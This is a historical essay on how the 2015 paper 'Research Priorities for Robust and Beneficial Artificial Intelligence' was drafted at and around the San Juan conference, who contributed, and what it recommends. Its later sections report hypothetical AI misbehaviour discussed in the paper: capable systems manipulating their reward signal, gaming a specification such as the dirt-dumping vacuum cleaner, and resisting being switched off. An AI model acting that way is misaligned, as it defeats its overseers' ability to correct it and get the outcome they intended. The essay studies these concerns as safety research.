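# The origins and authorship of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015)

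## What is the paper, and what was the conference behind it?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, is a ten-page article about research that could help society gain from artificial intelligence (AI) while avoiding its pitfalls. Its topics range from unemployment and legal liability for self-driving cars to verifying machines that modify themselves. It appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Tegmark was a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

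Two earlier texts have nearly the same title as the article. The first is an open letter from January 2015, a few paragraphs long, now online as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and for examples they point to an attached paper, the January document. This second text is much longer and has no authors' names under its title. One copy, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015" and names the drafters in a footnote on the first page. The article is a revision of the January document, with Russell, Dewey and Tegmark named as its authors. *AI Magazine* printed the open letter in the same issue as the article, on pages 3 and 4, as a *Letter to the Editor*.

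Russell and colleagues' descriptions of how these texts relate can mislead. They write in the article that it "was the basis for an open letter", which, read literally, would mean that an article from the end of the year came before a letter from January. The description fits the January document instead. A preprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), followed in February. According to the note attached to it, which reverses the relation, the article gives examples of the research that the open letter advocated.

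### A panel in 2009 and the warnings of 2014

Russell and his co-authors present their work as a "natural continuation" of earlier efforts, naming AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that it was a one-year study commissioned during his term as AAAI president in 2008–09. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the chairs, and gave them a broad remit that included public fears about losing control of intelligent machines. They worked in three groups and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which they chose partly because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

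According to the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's members were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group that looked at the question suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. It also thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, to minimise surprises.

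That last point is the real link to the article. Russell and his co-authors quote the passage at length, but they leave out the words that extend the panel's scepticism to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The omission is not trivial, because the article has a whole section on keeping control of very capable systems. They continued the panel's call for research, but took the danger of losing control more seriously than the panel had.

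By 2014 the concern had reached the newspapers. Russell and Tegmark wrote a short opinion piece with two physicists, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists it as published in The Huffington Post on 19 April 2014, under the title "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines". Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) also published it in Britain on 1 May, as *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent, whose headline omitted the other three authors. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term, economic dislocation in the medium term, and, in the longer term, whether anyone could control the technology at all. They complained that little serious research on these issues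 was being done outside four non-profit institutes.

The open letter and the January document both repeat this piece's remark that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence", and then add, as it did, that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence. The 2014 piece expressed hope for an end to war, disease and poverty, but the January 2015 texts omit war. At least part of the opening argument was therefore eight months old when the conference met, and two of the people who signed the 2014 piece later signed the article.

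Other warnings followed that year. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, and in October the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

FLI was one of the four institutes named in the opinion piece, although it officially launched only on 24 May 2014, at MIT. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, described an evening panel on technologies from synthetic biology to AI, moderated by the actor Alan Alda. FLI's scope was at first broader than AI. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in England, lists Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, among FLI's five founding members. The others were Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark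 and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard.

### The meeting in San Juan

Seven months after the launch, FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Guests arrived on the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as identifying "promising research directions" that would help maximise AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls, so the organisers wanted something like a list of research priorities from the start. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support. The three backers were closely linked, since Tallinn had co-founded both institutions. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) also lists Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as members of CSER's advisory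 board.

The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Five worked in industry: Horvitz at Microsoft, Peter Norvig at Google, and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had bought DeepMind, an AI company, a year earlier. The academics were Russell, Tegmark, Selman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Francesca Rossi of Padua, who was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. FLI separately credits seven local organisers, and Dewey is on neither list. Four of the seven were among FLI's five founders, and two of the others, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, also had a large part in the January document.

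The conference's attendance is fairly well known. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, has 77 entries, and the caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Seventy-two names appear in both, for a total of 84 people. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark are on both lists, as are five members of the sceptical AAAI panel: Selman, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich (by then AAAI's president), Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. Horvitz and Norvig are on neither, so we can't assume that everyone on the committee attended.

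What people said at the conference is only partly documented. FLI admitted no media and did not make the conference public until it was over. It also invoked the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it, but FLI's wording was stricter: "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". Most speakers gave permission for their slides, and the programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 listed talks. The exceptions are the talks by Hassabis, Musk and two lawyers, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. The slides show only what speakers planned to present, not what the audience objected to or what anyone conceded in the panel discussions or in the breakout sessions, which took up two afternoons on the beach.

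This is a serious gap in the history of the article. Russell and his co-authors say they drafted it "with input from the attendees", and they thank many of them by name, but an outsider cannot trace a recommendation to the person who argued for it in San Juan unless that person has chosen to speak. The published programme does not help, because it lists no session for drafting, discussing or approving a common text.

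Saturday morning went to review talks on the four conference themes. Calo spoke on law and Brynjolfsson on economics. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), took the question of how and when human-level AI might come, and Russell the long-term future. The longer sessions then combined a few short talks with a panel:

- **Economic impact (Saturday afternoon).** Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford discussed how to reap AI's economic bounty while limiting harm to the labour market.
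- **Human-level AI (Sunday morning).** Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, considered whether it would happen, when, and by what route, whether engineering or the emulation of a whole brain. The organisers asked speakers to leave machine goals and ethics for later in the day.
- **Intelligence explosion (Sunday afternoon).** Under the heading "science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke about likely outcomes, about containing a powerful system and about whether a "friendly" one was possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, sat on the panel with Legg, Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had popularised the term "singularity".
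- **Law and ethics (Monday morning).** Vladeck, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of autonomous weapons, took up liability, military systems and criminal uses of AI. The panel included Google's general counsel, Kent Walker.

The programme overlaps only partly with the January document, which has sections on economics and law and returns to Sunday afternoon's concerns throughout its long-term half. Both contain a joke in which self-driving cars halve annual US road deaths and their makers receive lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. The figures are 32,000 deaths and 16,000 lawsuits in the programme, and 40,000 and 20,000 in the January document. FLI's page is dated October 2015, so it is uncertain which version came first, but the drafters and the organisers were evidently drawing on the same material. The January document's technical core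 has four headings, none of which had its own session in San Juan. They are verification (roughly, whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether the specification was the right one), security (whether outsiders can manipulate the system) and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running).

### What the open letter asked for

The open letter is milder than the newspaper piece of the previous spring. Its signatories say that AI research is progressing steadily and has huge potential benefits, and they call for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" as its capabilities grow. They explain this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not ask for a law, a moratorium or a limit on research into AI's capabilities, and they do not name a sum of money. They do not mention human extinction, superintelligence or the intelligence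 explosion, and they refer to everything that might go wrong as "pitfalls". Anyone who thought AI worth studying with some care could sign, and thousands did, including three leading neural network researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, none of whom is on the conference lists. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what someone believed about the more speculative half of the January document.

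The letter became public in January 2015, but the exact day is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute now gives 28 October 2015 as the publication date, but that must be the date of the web page, because the bibliography of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* records a visit to the letter online on 26 August. Some version existed before the conference ended. In a notice on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), one Oxford participant described signing an open letter "circulated at the conference". The notice is a fairly recent recollection, written that December.

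### How participants remembered it

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, gave the fullest early account in MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, written in mid-2015. He had expected to hear objections at the conference to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He wrote that this consensus "resulted in" the open letter and the January document. But the letter was already circulating at the conference, so it seems most likely that the organisers brought drafts and the guests then endorsed or amended them.

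Soares was well placed to describe the conference, but he was hardly detached. His post went up the day before a MIRI fundraising drive. In it, he notes with satisfaction that the January document cites MIRI's work extensively and that MIRI had since received $300,000 in grants through FLI. The consensus, as he words it, is also limited. In 2009 the AAAI panel had agreed that there were challenges and that research would help, but doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely. Agreement in San Juan that "many challenges lie ahead" does not show whether Selman, Dietterich or the other members of that panel had changed their minds.

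In the epilogue to the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls that the aim was to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working", by getting people to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *Life 3.0*). Hindsight may have sharpened the phrase, but Tegmark expressed a similar idea in 2015. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, a reply to that year's question from the online magazine Edge, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the interesting question about AI was less what people think about it than "what we do about it". If that was the plan, the quick consensus is less surprising, because the organisers had chosen the guests and framed a question on which people with very different expectations of AI could agree.

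Journalists were kept out, so first-hand accounts can come only from people FLI invited, and those by Soares and Tegmark are both favourable. The closest thing to dissent is second-hand, in the article's conclusion, where Russell and colleagues acknowledge that some people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They do not name the critics or say whether any of them had been in San Juan.

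## Who drafted the paper, and what did the others named in it contribute?

The main evidence is the drafting footnote in the January document. According to it, Russell and colleagues drafted "the initial version" with "major input" from János Kramár and Richard Mallah, and 17 other named people "and many others" gave "valuable feedback".

Most of this sentence reappears in the article's acknowledgements. The drafters' names have moved to the byline, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, has been added to the people thanked for feedback, who now number 18. She may have commented on a later draft, or the drafters may have left her out the first time. Russell and colleagues also thank Serkan Cabi and David Stanley for help with editing and formatting, presumably to prepare the text for the magazine. But they kept the words "initial version", so the credits still describe the January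 text and include very little about who worked on it during the rest of 2015.

Both texts list the authors as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, in that order. The order isn't alphabetical, and it isn't by seniority either, because Dewey, a research fellow, comes before Tegmark, a full professor. In computer science, an order like this often reflects how much each person contributed. That may be the case here, but neither text includes a statement of who wrote what.

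### The three authors

Russell was the only established AI researcher of the three. In the preprint's biographies, Russell and colleagues list his fellowships of AAAI and two other learned societies, the Computers and Thought Award, and a research chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. According to the Future of Life Institute's conference booklet, he was also developing a seismic monitoring system for the United Nations to help verify a nuclear treaty.

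Five of the January document's 95 references are to works that Russell wrote or co-wrote, including his textbook and two papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. These references are weak evidence that he wrote the passages where they appear, because co-authors routinely cite each other and anyone writing about AI in 2015 might have cited the standard textbook.

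Russell may also have written the open letter. In the introduction to an April 2015 interview with him, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Quanta Magazine's journalist wrote that he "drafted and became the first signatory of" the letter. This is not Russell's own account, and it concerns only the letter. The letter and the paper share some wording, such as the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but that does not show which text came first or who wrote the shared sentence.

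Dewey's fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), named after Alexander Tamas, was unusually close to the paper's subject because it was specifically for work on superintelligent machines and where AI was heading. He had previously worked at Google, Intel Labs Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The January document's references include work by Russell and Tegmark but none by Dewey.

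The clearest account of Dewey's part comes from his employer. *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), an Oxford Martin School news item of 22 January, calls him "one of the principal authors" and says he drafted the document with Russell and Tegmark. Dewey says in it that he is pleased that the kind of research FHI had been "pushing for so hard" was gaining acceptance among AI researchers, but he does not describe how the three divided the work. The next day the school added the January document to its list of publications, with Dewey as the only named author. The school was probably just recording its own staff's output, since its news item had named all three the day before.

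Another record is probably Dewey's too. In December 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) posted an entry that reads "Organizer / technical agenda author", followed by the name of the conference and a link to the January document. The entry doesn't include a person's name, but another posted the same day contains the words "my commentary", so both appear to come from individual researchers' CVs. Several people from FHI went to San Juan, including Bostrom, but only Dewey was among the drafters, and it is hard to see who else at FHI could have claimed to be the agenda's author.

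The word "organizer" is harder to confirm, because Dewey is on neither of the Future of Life Institute's two published lists of organisers. He may have helped informally, or he may have counted writing the agenda as organising.

Tegmark was a physicist and the president of FLI. His entry in the conference booklet lists interests from cosmology to neuroscience and "the ultimate nature of reality". By the time of the article, his biography described research at the interface of physics and AI. The January document cites one of his papers, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge", in a passage on whether concepts a machine has learned will still hold in radically new situations. More important for the document's history, he was the only drafter on both the scientific committee and the team of local organisers.

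### Kramár and Mallah

Neither text defines "major input". The phrase ranks Kramár and Mallah between the three drafters and the people thanked for feedback, and they kept that position when the article came out.

Kramár had studied mathematics at Toronto and statistics at Harvard, and had spent a year in algorithmic trading. He also knew MIRI's work well. In the summer of 2010 he was briefly a visiting fellow at the organisation that became MIRI, where he worked on questions about superintelligent AI, and in 2014 he organised two workshops in Boston for MIRI's MIRIx series. The conference booklet describes him as a researcher and event organiser at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He was probably unpaid, since FLI's *Past Volunteers* page lists him.

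Mallah had a full-time job outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI), running AI research at Cambridge Semantics, a software company. He had earlier worked on risk management at the investment firm BlackRock during the financial crisis. FLI's *AI Open Letter* page lists his signature under his company title. He was also a member of FLI, helped organise the conference and sat on its panel about human-level AI. Throughout 2015 he represented FLI at technical meetings. Conn (2015) mentions in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, that he ran FLI's booth at a large machine learning conference in July and collected signatures for a later open letter on autonomous weapons.

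A longer companion text from FLI, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, is the best clue to what the two men contributed. It opens with the same paragraphs as the January document and keeps its main headings, but adds many more questions under them, and chapters on forecasting and on policy. One added question is how long workers displaced by earlier waves of automation took to find new jobs. In the introduction, FLI thanks Dewey, Russell and Tegmark for their "invaluable work on the research priorities document". It then credits Kramár, Mallah, Tegmark and two others with "lists of additional research projects and directions".

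The date of the Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) is uncertain. Its page is from January 2016, but the text addresses "potential grantees", which would fit early 2015, when FLI was inviting applications for research grants. The survey distinguishes the people who wrote the priorities document from those who supplied topics. Kramár and Mallah may likewise have proposed questions for the priorities document, which the three drafters then selected and wrote up. This is a guess from a related text, and Kramár and Mallah could equally have written whole paragraphs.

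Four of the five people credited with drafting or major input therefore had a role at FLI. Tegmark ran it, Kramár and Mallah worked for it as members or volunteers, and Russell was on its scientific advisory board by the end of 2015. Only Dewey seems to have had no formal position there. People at FLI also treated the document as their own. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) refers to it as "our research priorities", and Mallah (2017) acknowledged borrowing heavily from "FLI's previous research priorities document" for a much larger map of AI safety research. FLI's involvement is less visible in the *AI Magazine* article, which has three academics on the byline and names FLI only in the last sentence of Tegmark's biography.

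### The people thanked for feedback

The 18 people thanked in the article are mostly AI researchers, with a few specialists in economics, law and ethics. The table lists each person's role in the conference and whether the January document cites any of their work.

| Person | Field and affiliation | Part in the conference | Work cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich | Machine learning; Oregon State, AAAI president | Panellist, law and ethics | No |
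| Dileep George | AI; Vicarious | Speaker, human-level AI | No |
| Demis Hassabis | AI; DeepMind | Committee; speaker, human-level AI | No |
| Bill Hibbard | Machine intelligence; Wisconsin | Attended | Yes |
| Eric Horvitz | AI; Microsoft | Committee; not listed as attending | Yes |
| Leslie Pack Kaelbling | AI and robotics; MIT | Not listed as attending | No |
| Michael Osborne | Machine learning; Oxford | Speaker, economics | Yes |
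| David Parkes | AI and economics; Harvard | Attended | No |
| Francesca Rossi | AI; Padua | Committee; panellist, human-level AI | No |
| Bart Selman | AI; Cornell | Committee; speaker, intelligence explosion | Yes |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics; Imperial College London | Committee; panellist, intelligence explosion | Yes |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economics; MIT | Committee; speaker, economics | Yes |
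| James Manyika | Economics; McKinsey | Speaker, economics | Yes |
| Ryan Calo | Law; Washington | Speaker and panellist, law | Yes |
| Heather Roff | Ethics of weapons; Denver | Speaker, law and ethics | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | Cosmology; FLI founder | Local organiser | No |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Psychology; FLI founder | Local organiser | No |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | Attended | No |

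Sixteen of the 18 are in both the booklet of biographies and the caption to the group photograph, but Horvitz and Kaelbling are in neither. Russell and his co-authors write that they drafted the article with input from the conference's attendees, and refer readers to the acknowledgements for details. If the attendance lists are right, at least these two gave their comments some other way. Horvitz was on the organising committee and could easily have seen a draft before or after the meeting. Kaelbling had no listed role, so someone probably sent her the text.

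Six of the committee's eleven members are on the feedback list, and two more, Russell and Tegmark, were authors. The other three are Norvig, Legg and Suleyman. Their absence is weak evidence that they did not contribute, because the list ends with "and many others" and omits some people whose ideas appear throughout the document. The drafters cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* repeatedly, mostly in the long-term half, but do not thank him. They also cite seven works that Soares wrote or co-wrote at MIRI without thanking him, though they do thank Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that the open letter "cites several MIRI papers". He must have meant the attached document, since the letter is only a few paragraphs long.

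The survey has its own feedback list of 29 names, among them FLI volunteers and people working on long-term AI risk, such as Soares, Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI. Only five of the 18 people thanked in the article are on it. Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi, all prominent in AI's learned societies, are missing. FLI may have sought comments on the priorities document from senior figures in AI and relied on its own circle for the longer survey. Or the drafters may have named the best-known people who commented and put the rest under "many others".

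Nine of the 18 had work cited in the January document, often in the section closest to their field. Brynjolfsson, Manyika and Osborne appear under economics, for instance, and Calo and Roff under law and ethics. They may have commented mainly on those sections or suggested the references, but the credits do not link anyone to a particular passage.

People who gave feedback on the document did not necessarily agree with it. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Parkes had all served on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and could have commented while keeping their doubts.

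### Was it written at the conference or before it?

In FLI's review of 2015, Conn wrote that the document "emerged as the key product of the conference". Cecilia Tilli, a project manager at FHI who was in San Juan, wrote in Slate in March 2015 that the letter was "the product of a four-day conference" (Tilli, 2015). Soares also thought that the letter and the document had resulted from the consensus there.

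There is some evidence that work started earlier. The January document cites a website on probabilistic numerics, a branch of statistics and computing, with an access date of 27 November 2014, five weeks before the conference. Somebody may, however, have copied the reference and its date from notes made for another purpose. Another web reference, to a petition against autonomous weapons, has an access date of January 2015, so the drafters were still adding or checking sources that month. Neither reference appears in the published article.

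The dates also make it doubtful that drafting began in San Juan, where the conference ended on 5 January. According to CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed the letter. If the document was attached to the letter by then, the drafters would have had six days after the conference to write nearly eight dense pages, compile 95 references and collect comments from 17 people. Even counting to 23 January, the date on the surviving copy, they would have had less than three weeks. They could have finished in that time, but the November reference makes an earlier start more likely.

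The lawsuit joke in both the January document and the conference programme is weak evidence that the same people wrote them. The same sentence appears in the survey with a reference, so the joke probably came from someone else's work, and the organisers and the drafters could have borrowed it separately.

The three authors, with Kramár and Mallah, most likely had at least a partial draft before the Puerto Rico conference, then revised it in response to comments made there and in the weeks around it. This fits FLI's account fairly well if "product" means the text the meeting discussed and endorsed. It also fits the FHI entry, whose author called the document a "technical agenda", a natural name for something prepared in advance.

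None of the three authors appears to have published an account of the drafting. The copy dated 23 January is evidently not the first version, since its footnote refers to an "initial version" and the Oxford Martin School had described the document as published the day before. Without a copy from December 2014 or the first days of January, nobody can tell whether the guests at the San Juan conference reshaped the list of priorities or mostly approved what the drafters had brought.

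## What does the paper recommend, and what changed before publication?

The article is closer to a list of research topics, most of them questions, than a set of recommendations. Russell and colleagues describe the topics as examples and warn that the list is not exhaustive. Despite the word "priorities" in the title, they do not rank the topics, estimate their cost or say who should work on them.

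The paper divides its research topics into short-term and long-term. The short-term topics cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The long-term topics are almost entirely in computer science and concern systems that might one day "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks".

In economics, "Research Priorities" asks which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether the resulting inequality will follow lines of race, class and gender, and whether GDP per person is still a good measure of a heavily automated economy. It also asks what determines whether groups who don't need to work for economic security flourish, citing aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of Qatar today. The legal and ethical questions are about liability, privacy, weapons and the duties of computer scientists. One is how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone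 against near-certain and expensive damage to property. The paper mentions Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission but does not endorse it.

The computer science topics come under four headings, one for each way a system can fail to do what people want. The long-term half uses the same four headings.

| Area | Question in the article | A short-term topic | A long-term topic |
|---|---|---|---|
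| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a system that learns will meet its design criteria | Proving things about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Deciding what good behaviour means in each application | Building systems that can learn human values |
| Security | None | Removing flaws that attackers could exploit | Confining systems that might do harm |
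| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Passing control between a car and its driver | Building systems that do not resist being switched off |

### What a proof leaves out

Verification had already produced impressive results by 2015. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) that its developers had mathematically checked against a formal specification. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, but in October 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

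AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary software for two reasons. First, a programmer can define correct behaviour for ordinary software in terms of a known machine, but a robot works in surroundings its designers know only partly. It may be practical to prove only that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. Second, systems that learn are hard to verify. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error will be at most ε", but these mostly cover simplified settings, such as training examples drawn independently from one unchanging source. Even there, a meaningful guarantee can require far too many examples.

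The article's central technical point is its explanation of why even a perfect proof would not be enough. A verification theorem has the form φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the system's behaviour will satisfy the requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still fail in two ways.

The assumptions may be false. If engineers prove that a car will always stop in time on a dry road, the theorem is still true when it snows, but the car may not stop in time.

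The system may also satisfy ψ but do something nobody wants. The article's example, from Russell's textbook with Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its dust container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. This meets the requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

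The two failures can also combine. Suppose a vacuum cleaner is required to clear the floor of small objects (ψ), on the assumption that every small object is rubbish (φ). If someone drops an earring, the machine satisfies ψ by vacuuming it up, and the result is bad only because φ was false.

Better proofs cannot fix a wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues write that "it is not possible to verify the specification", because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. The vacuum cleaner is easy to fix because everyone can see what its owner wanted. In the paper's long-term half, they imagine writing a whole body of law as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Even a literal version would be far beyond current abilities, and it would work badly because lawmakers expect people to interpret the law flexibly.

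The authors think a very capable system rewarded for good behaviour would probably try to manipulate the reward signal directly. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They therefore want research on machines that learn what people value, partly by watching what people do.

Verification also becomes harder in the long term if systems can rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is accurate without becoming inconsistent. So a machine that designed a successor with the same powers of reasoning could not prove the successor trustworthy in that way. In 2015 the authors did not know whether anyone could get around this limit.

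Control matters because the other safeguards may fail. A system that chooses the best actions for completing a task will tend to avoid being stopped, so it could resist its owners when they try to switch it off or give it another job. The article recommends research on how to build systems that don't behave this way, which it calls "corrigible", a term from a paper by Soares and others.

### The home insurance argument

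Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future justifies a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Many AI researchers in 2015 thought human-level AI was too remote to worry about. Russell and colleagues do not claim that it is near, but they argue that few people could be very confident that the chance is negligible, because eminent scientists have been badly wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", and in 1956 Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge".

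This is a clever argument for a divided field, since members of the sceptical AAAI panel could accept it without changing their minds about an intelligence explosion. But it leaves a lot open. Let p be the chance that very capable AI arrives and does serious harm if nobody does the research, r the share of that risk that the research would remove, L the size of the loss and c the cost. The research is worth doing if

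p × r × L > c.

The insurance passage covers only part of p, the chance that such AI arrives at all. The case that it would then do harm rests on the arguments about validity and control. The authors give no estimate for L or r. The comparison with insurance is weakest on r, because an insurer has a contract to pay if the house burns down, but research done decades in advance might turn out to be useless.

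The historical examples are also selective, because the many doubters who were right are mostly forgotten. Rutherford and Woolley show that confident experts can be wrong, which is a good reason for humility, but their mistakes don't show how likely human-level AI was.

The argument is strong mainly because the paper calls for so little. If c is small, it is hard to object to some research on the problem. But the argument would not help a funder choose between spending one million dollars and one billion, or between the topics on the list.

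### Where the ideas came from

The references in the two halves of the January document are quite different. In the short-term half, Russell and colleagues mostly cite economists, lawyers and mainstream computer scientists, on subjects like control theory, malware and the verification of neural networks. They cite 39 works in the long-term half, including the seven by Soares and his colleagues at MIRI, three by Bill Hibbard and two by Bostrom. None of these twelve appears in the short-term half. Of the seven by Soares and his colleagues, six were technical reports that MIRI had issued itself and one was a workshop paper.

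The drafters put these works next to more established ones. On how an agent should reason when its behaviour is correlated with that of others, they cite an article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, a workshop paper co-written by Yudkowsky, and an undergraduate honours thesis. On reasoning with limited computing power, they cite a 1987 paper by Horvitz and a 1995 paper by Russell and Devika Subramanian. A computer scientist who had never heard of MIRI would therefore encounter its questions as extensions of familiar work. That may be fair, since the technical problems overlap, but the citations don't show that the game theorists shared MIRI's worries about superintelligence.

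At least one reference is evidently a mistake. When discussing whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, the drafters cite a 2000 article by Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein about "autonomous institutional arrangements" in environmental treaties. Somebody may have found it by searching for "autonomous". The reference is still in Russell and colleagues' published version, so apparently nobody who commented on or edited the document had checked it.

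### What changed between January and publication

The authors did not add or remove a section during 2015. Apart from changes to the names credited, most revisions are a sentence or less. The February 2016 preprint helps to show who made them. In January, Russell and colleagues wrote that small improvements in AI were "worth large sums of money". In the magazine, those improvements "have significant economic value", but the preprint keeps the January wording, so a copy-editor probably made that change. The more important changes described below are in both the magazine and the preprint, so they are probably the authors' own.

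The published version dropped seven of the draft's 95 references and added none. Two had been cited in a deleted sentence about Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating an integral and the uncertainty of that estimate from a limited number of calculations. The drafters had thought that such work might help people make strong statements about how well machine learning algorithms perform. Three more had been cited in a deleted list of methods for machine ethics: semantic networks for case-based reasoning, hierarchical constraint satisfaction and weighted prospective abduction. The last two were websites. The authors did not explain the cuts, but the two deleted passages were among the most specialised in the document, and many readers of a general AI magazine would not have missed them.

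An uncorrected cross-reference may be a trace of an earlier draft. In the long-term section on validity, the authors describe strong guarantees for machine learning as "an area we highlighted for short-term validity research", but in both texts the short-term discussion of such guarantees is under verification. Perhaps the drafters moved it there before 23 January and forgot to change the later sentence.

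The passage on weapons changed more in meaning. In January, Russell and colleagues asked how to fit lethal autonomous weapons into the chain of command "so that responsibility and liability be distributed". In the article, they ask how to do it so that responsibility and liability "remain associated with specific human actors". This wording implies that particular people should always be answerable, whereas the earlier version could describe an arrangement in which everyone is slightly responsible and nobody can be blamed. They also added a question about whether such weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". FLI had been collecting signatures for an open letter on autonomous weapons in the meantime, which may explain the sharper tone. The article still leaves open whether a ban would be practical.

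The description of whom a machine observes in inverse reinforcement learning also changed. In January the drafters described this person or machine as "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself", while the article uses "rational or nearly rational actor". This looks like a correction, because someone still learning by trial and error makes many bad choices, and an observer who took those choices at face value would misread what the person wanted. The new definition assumes that the choices are mostly good. That assumption is doubtful for human beings too, and both versions suggest using other models of how people think.

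Two small additions strengthen existing arguments. The article notes that Rutherford made the "moonshine" remark less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It also explains that a literal version of the law would not be enough for a machine, because the people who interpret laws presumably share background values that the machine may lack.

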